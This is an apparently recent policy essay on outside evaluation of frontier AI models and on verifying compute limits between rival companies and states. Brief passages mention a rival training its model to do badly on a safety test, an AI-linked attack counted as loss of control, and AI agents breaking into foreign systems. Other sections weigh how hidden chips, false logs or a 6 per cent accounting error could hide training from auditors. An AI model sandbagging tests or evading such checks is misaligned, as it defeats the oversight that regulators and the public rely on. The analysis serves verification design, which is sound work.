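The Hugging Face attack prompted the current round of promises. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, meaning outside teams that have desks, badges and company laptops and are free to publish their findings. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, and a company that appoints an evaluator for a week of narrow tests could plausibly claim to have complied.

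California has begun to set legal rules for independent checks on AI. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate and regulate "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors and requires them to be objective and independent of the companies they assess. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These dates leave all of 2027 to voluntary arrangements, which is a long time given that Anthropic alone completed three training runs between July and October.

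Until then, California's main instrument is SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy as well as to reduce risk now. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The first two are weaknesses in verification. If officials receive a company's framework and incident reports but have no one able to test the model, they mostly have to rely on the company's claims.

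The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model through its interface or other technical means, including source code. On paper, the Commission can demand more access than OpenAI has given any of its four assessors the right to demand.

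Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei proposed has been binding in the EU since August 2025, including adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents. The overlap is partial, because those duties fall on the developer, and the AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. EU officials can demand evidence once they suspect a problem, but an evaluator working inside the company is more likely to become suspicious.

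The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, wants audits to be graded. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four assurance levels, from an audit limited in time and scope to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. Grades would distinguish between very different assessments. SecureBio's four days with Astra and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are both independent assessments, but the second can support claims that the first can't. Legislators could also require a higher grade as a model approaches a capability threshold.

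### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

Developers currently choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group selling Anthropic's tools. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. The letter's conditions are that evaluators don't belong to frontier developers, don't have other significant business with them, and don't accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition.

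METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed other ties to them. It receives access to models without paying for all the compute and shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks is among those who question its independence. The disclosures help readers judge METR's work, but it still has an incentive to stay on good terms with companies that can withdraw access.

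Anthropic replies that the money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. That would address payment, but the developer would still choose the evaluator and could pick the most lenient of several qualified organisations. A regulator could assign the evaluator instead, or at least require the developer to explain publicly why it replaced one.

Short deadlines are easier to fix. An embedded team can start work months before release, and a law could set a minimum testing period such as the 20 business days in AEF-1. Developers would object that a month's delay is expensive in a competitive market. The cost is smaller if testing starts on an earlier checkpoint and the final weeks cover only what has changed.

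Evaluators may also leak secrets, or publish them in good faith. The dispute is sharpest when the confidential information is also the evidence for the evaluators' conclusions. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

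McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the details from the public and competitors, but not from a regulator with secure facilities, who could read the full version and confirm that the redactions were honest. METR did the next best thing by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

The shortage of skilled people is the hardest problem. NPR reports an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR's chief executive says it has struggled to hire enough researchers even after raising money. People who can do the work have often worked for AI companies or will be offered jobs there. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Banning all such connections would leave very few evaluators, so it is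 more realistic to require evaluators to disclose them and to wait before joining a company they have assessed.

Evaluation capacity should grow, as Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. AI can also do more of the reading, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, but Greenblatt's experience suggests that human researchers must still check the conclusions. In the meantime, regulators will have to reserve deep access for the few models near a capability threshold.

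### What follows a failed check

So far, the developer has usually decided whether to release a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. No law required this, and it was a sacrifice for a company with competitors close behind. But deciding not to release a model doesn't by itself stop a company from using it internally, and the Hugging Face attack began with internal use.

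Promises made in advance have proved easy to revise. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause when safeguards weren't ready, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a lone pause might only give the lead to a less careful company. But a company is also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the commitment now lapses when outsiders would most want it to hold.

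Even a firm commitment needs an agreed finding that its threshold has been met. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI plausibly makes capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, is compatible with either view. Someone other than the company should decide whether the threshold has been met if the decision has serious consequences.

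Regulators' powers differ greatly. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A 3 per cent fine on a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the same company would take in within half an hour, but gives no official the power to block a model. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court might order changes, but probably long after OpenAI has replaced the models concerned.

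A law could instead base the regulator's order on when a model fails a check. If it fails during training, the regulator could pause the run until the developer has found the cause and an evaluator has repeated the test. If it fails before internal use, the regulator could require the developer to keep it in an isolated environment with no access to the company's code or the weights of other models. If it fails before release, the regulator could order a delay or a limited launch, and if it fails after release, the regulator could order the company to remove a dangerous function from its servers. An order after release doesn't work on an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them, so the last effective check on such a model comes before the developer publishes the weights.

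## Could rival companies and states verify such rules on each other?

A developer that pauses after a failed check falls behind its competitors unless they face the same rule, and governments have the same worry about each other. Rivals could already find most large data centres that nobody is trying to hide and confirm that the chips in a known one are switched off. They can't yet confirm with much confidence that running chips do only permitted work, and no available method would reliably reveal a small hidden training run.

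### Cheating and spying

Rivals have to guard against both cheating by the party under inspection and spying by the inspector. The inspected party may keep false logs or run a second data centre, for example. Giving the inspector more access makes cheating harder, but it also makes theft easier, because the evidence that best proves compliance (the weights, data and code) is also what a competitor would most like to steal.

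In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for verification methods that protect secrets and still work against a state determined to hide a violation. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Neither side can rely on the other's equipment, because a state that distrusts a chip's manufacturer won't trust the chip's record of what it ran. They therefore propose that both sides vet the monitoring devices, and that the data be analysed on small clusters that both can guard.

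Competing companies in one country can verify each other's compliance more easily than rival states can, because their government can demand records and punish false ones, and an auditor can see two companies' secrets without passing them on. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That auditor will monitor model safety, so it won't necessarily tell a company how its competitors use their chips. The United States and China have no authority above them that could appoint an auditor.

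### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements. They assume any group of chips large enough to break the rules must be monitored. A verifier then has to track new chips, find existing ones their owners haven't declared, and make sure monitored chips stay within the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude the search for hidden chips would fail first as limits on training become stricter.

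New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC does nearly all the advanced manufacturing, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or governments could halt production if tracking failed. If this worked, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

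That search would start with large gaps in what is known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

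Satellite images can help identify the largest sites. An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Much of the difference comes from cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a small building, while a 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel.

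The table shows what a hidden facility of each size could train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent use, 100,000 of them perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to train with 10²⁶ FLOP | With 10²⁵ | With 10²⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
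| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Two of the eight proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would need eight years for a run that size, so satellites would give a useful warning. MIRI's proposal would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a size the same site could reach in three days. To enforce that limit, verifiers would have to find facilities that fit inside a shipping container.

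These estimates assume that the owner isn't hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to conceal. Their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Once verifiers know where the chips are, they need to learn what the chips are running. Baker and colleagues propose that the owner declare every large job and that verifiers re-run a sample to check the declarations. Sensors would separately estimate how much work the cluster had done, for instance from its power use. If the declared jobs added up to less than that estimate, the owner would have to explain the difference.

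Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle reveal a violation on its own.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what each chip ran | One side may distrust the manufacturer |
| Taps on the network between chips | A copy of the traffic, to compare with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
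| Power meters and other sensors | An independent estimate of total work | Needs trusted clusters and better analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Fails if the few people involved are loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Fails if they lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without permission | Outsiders can't easily check it |

Several weak layers of verification can be reliable together if they fail independently. If each had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But a state that staffs a secret project with a few trusted people weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the true chance of missing a violation would be higher.

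Sensors would also have to be very accurate. Suppose a cluster runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed, but the owner's declared jobs account for only 37.6 per cent. The difference is 6 per cent of all the work done, and the owner could blame it on slow software.

### Sorting a company's computing into categories

Verifiers may also need to know the purpose of a job. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check whether companies are "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Companies would move computing power away from making models more capable and towards other uses, such as serving customers. The system would work in four steps:

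1. The company logs every job, including who started it, the chips and time it used, the model and data involved, and any further jobs it launched. It records whether customers' conversations feed into training.
2. The company converts different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its computing power was idle.
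3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company without pacing uses 66 per cent of its computing for capabilities work and 19 per cent to serve customers. With pacing, it uses 20 per cent for capabilities work and 51 per cent to serve customers.

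The sample of 30 projects could be quite effective, because a project's chance of selection rises with the compute it uses. If one disguised capabilities project used 10 per cent of the compute in the non-capabilities category, the sample would include it about 96 per cent of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the description and the logs. That may be hard, because Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and they admit there are many borderline cases. Thorough capability tests are one example, because they can include fine-tuning. A pacing rule should state how to count such tests, or it will discourage them.

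Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could do work on unlogged computers or misclassify the work it logs. Executives might lie, staff might deceive the executives, or reviewers under pressure might gradually count more work as safety research. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and a trial in which a red team tried to hide work from the auditors would be better evidence.

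A simpler rule would leave auditors less to classify. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which governments could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Auditors would then only need to look for training. But the ban would presumably also stop safety research that involves training models.

### What could a 6 per cent error hide?

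If a company has 100,000 H100s and 6 per cent of their work goes unaccounted for, the company could put about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day into a hidden run.

| Hidden training | FLOP | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model at the US state threshold | 10²⁶ | 16 months |
| A model at the EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 7 weeks |
| A small distilled model | 4 × 10²⁴ | 19 days |
| Fine-tuning an open model on biology papers | 5 × 10²² | 6 hours |

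A company that took 16 months to secretly train a 10²⁶ FLOP model would risk discovery the whole time, and the model would probably be out of date by the end because training methods improve quickly. Compute accounting can therefore make the largest hidden runs impractical, but it can't rule out distillation, fine-tuning and other methods that need so little compute that many such runs would fit within the accounting's margin of error.

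The result also depends on cluster size. With a million H100s and the same percentage error, the company could finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in seven weeks. To keep the run at 16 months, auditors would have to cut the error to 0.6 per cent. An agreement should therefore limit unaccounted compute both in FLOP and as a percentage.

A 6 per cent error matters less for Dean and Larsen's purpose. If a company promised to use 20 per cent of its compute for capabilities work and really used 26 per cent, it would exceed its limit by almost a third, but it would still have cut that work by well over half from the original 66 per cent. The audit might therefore be enough to confirm a general slowdown, even if it were useless for showing that nobody had secretly trained a model to help with biological weapons.

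Capability checks can partly make up for this. Governments can't test a hidden model, but they can test declared models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, using the best available methods, to estimate what a rival's hidden model could do. If the declared models proved dangerous, governments would need defences that work even if someone cheats.

### Agreeing on safety tests

Suppose two states agree that neither will release a model widely until it passes a test of how much it helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Baker and colleagues use a rule like this as an example. The developer's state has to show that it tested the right model, which it could do with attestation on a cluster that both states trust. They also have to agree on what the score means.

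A state could gain commercially by declaring a rival's model dangerous and delaying its release. The rival could train its model to do badly on the test. Both problems get worse if the states decide how to judge the results only after seeing them, so they should fix the pass mark and the test conditions beforehand, as a domestic regulator would.

The best test conditions are also the hardest to accept, because a government that supplies a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests is giving a rival the model's most dangerous form. The test questions can also be sensitive, because a detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen may contain information that would help someone make one.

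Open-weight models avoid some of this. American and British testers could examine China's Kimi K3 without Beijing's help. China can't examine the leading American models this way, and neither China nor the United States can test models that the other keeps for internal use. Joint work on open models would let officials find out whether two teams get the same result before anything important depends on it.

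Governments could also share testing methods without sharing models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this one of the most valuable possible outcomes of US-China talks and suggests using non-governmental meetings for the less sensitive parts. Sharing methods would not prove that either side had used them, but it would make later results easier to interpret.

### Are the methods ready, and must inspectors visit?

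Koopmanschap and Barten are the most optimistic about chips that verifiers know about. They think inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-run jobs are together technically sufficient, because inspectors can always shut down a facility if they remain unsure. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get round the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress.

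Much of this disagreement comes from people having different checks in mind. It is simple to confirm that a chip has no power. It is a research problem to confirm that a busy chip is serving customers and not training a forbidden model, without seeing the customers' data or the model. An agreement that lets the AI industry keep operating needs this harder check.

Koopmanschap and Barten's tables list on-site inspectors in seven of the eight proposals. The exception is Anthony Aguirre's, which relies on measures such as licences, cryptographic proofs of training and remote kill switches. Baker and colleagues don't count inspectors among their six layers, though the tables list on-site and short-notice inspections for their paper. Someone would still have to install the sensors and check them for tampering.

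*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), a study led from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses on verification methods and does not specify a compute limit. According to the same tables, its options include inspectors, cameras, on-chip and off-chip monitoring, visits to chip factories and whistleblower protection. Scher and Thiergart's report for MIRI is broader, covering up to a hundred measures. The agreement on inspectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because MIRI staff contributed to the Oxford study, and Koopmanschap and Barten take much of their monitoring scheme from MIRI.

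States might still refuse to let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They acknowledge that these obstacles may matter before the technical ones do. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviews two sceptics, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two presidents to make a deal directly after an AI disaster, and says that the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't yet exist. He could be right about this even if inspectors can verify that known chips are switched off, because a state could continue somewhere else.

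### How strict should the limits be?

MIRI would set very low limits to address training methods that need little compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and would monitor groups of more than about 16 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Of the eight proposals, this agreement is the only one that would gather chips into monitored facilities.

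The case for such low limits is strongest if nobody can verify that a powerful model is safe. Neither tests nor interpretability can yet rule out hidden aims, so a rule that applies only after a model is proven dangerous might take effect too late. Inspectors can at least measure compute. But the limit has major drawbacks. It is below the training compute of Kimi K2.5 and many other models that people already use without catastrophe. It would also require the most intrusive inspections, and small hidden sites would still be the hardest violations to find.

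The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, favours preparing now and leaving restrictions for later. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan respond to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. They find the companies' progress towards full automation plausible but are less sure how dangerous it would be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed that the government define thresholds at which automated research would pose severe risks. The government would push a company to move resources to safer work only if the company crossed one of these thresholds.

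They also want the government to speed up verification research immediately. That seems right even for people who doubt that a slowdown will be needed, because the research costs little compared with a training run, and leaders making a deal in a hurry could use only the tools that already existed. The threshold is the weak point, because someone has to detect whether a company has crossed it, and METR's findings at Anthropic left that in dispute.

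ChinaTalk questions whether the United States needs an agreement with China. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap between them might stay about the same. This is a good reason not to make every domestic rule depend on an agreement with China. But holding models back doesn't address the risk from a dangerous model that China develops independently, or reassure China about what American companies are doing internally.

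### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of verification often point to nuclear arms control. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology made extraordinary cooperation on nuclear weapons possible. Baker and colleagues add that rivals cooperated relatively quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years. The inspectors checked what left the factory without learning how to build it, which is close to what an AI agreement would need.

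Chips also resemble nuclear material in some ways. Few places can make them, large facilities are hard to hide, and inspectors can count them. The accounting problem is similar too. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year with a 1 per cent measurement error, 80 kg could go missing without a clear sign in the accounts. Inspectors therefore add seals, cameras and visits, just as Baker and colleagues would add further checks to compute accounting.

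But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. A missile is also recognizable on sight, whereas the same chips can serve customers and, hours later, train a forbidden model. The nuclear record is therefore a good guide to inspecting buildings and counting chips, but it offers little help with judging what a model can do or removing copies that have already spread.

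Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. This practice would transfer easily to AI. An agreement could make an unexplained refusal a breach in itself, so that a state couldn't avoid blame by withholding evidence.

### What are the United States and China discussing?

The US and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they haven't announced any plan to verify each other's claims. The talks grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. In July, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that concerns about access and verification could disrupt them. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

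Five days later, after another summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The agenda has come closest to safety checks in a remark by Bessent, who expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Comparing methods would be useful, but it would not let either side confirm the other's test results.

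Even the incident channel lacked basic details in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

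Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad. China may be reluctant to tell American inspectors where its chips are while Washington is trying to limit how many it has.

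Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that each side can check. It covers oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring, and says that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing.

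Incident reports would be a sensible place to start, because the other side can sometimes check them without inspectors. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system, the victim has its own logs. If one government's warnings repeatedly matched the other's records, officials would have some evidence that it was reporting honestly. The two governments could then jointly test an open-weight model, which neither would have to hand over.
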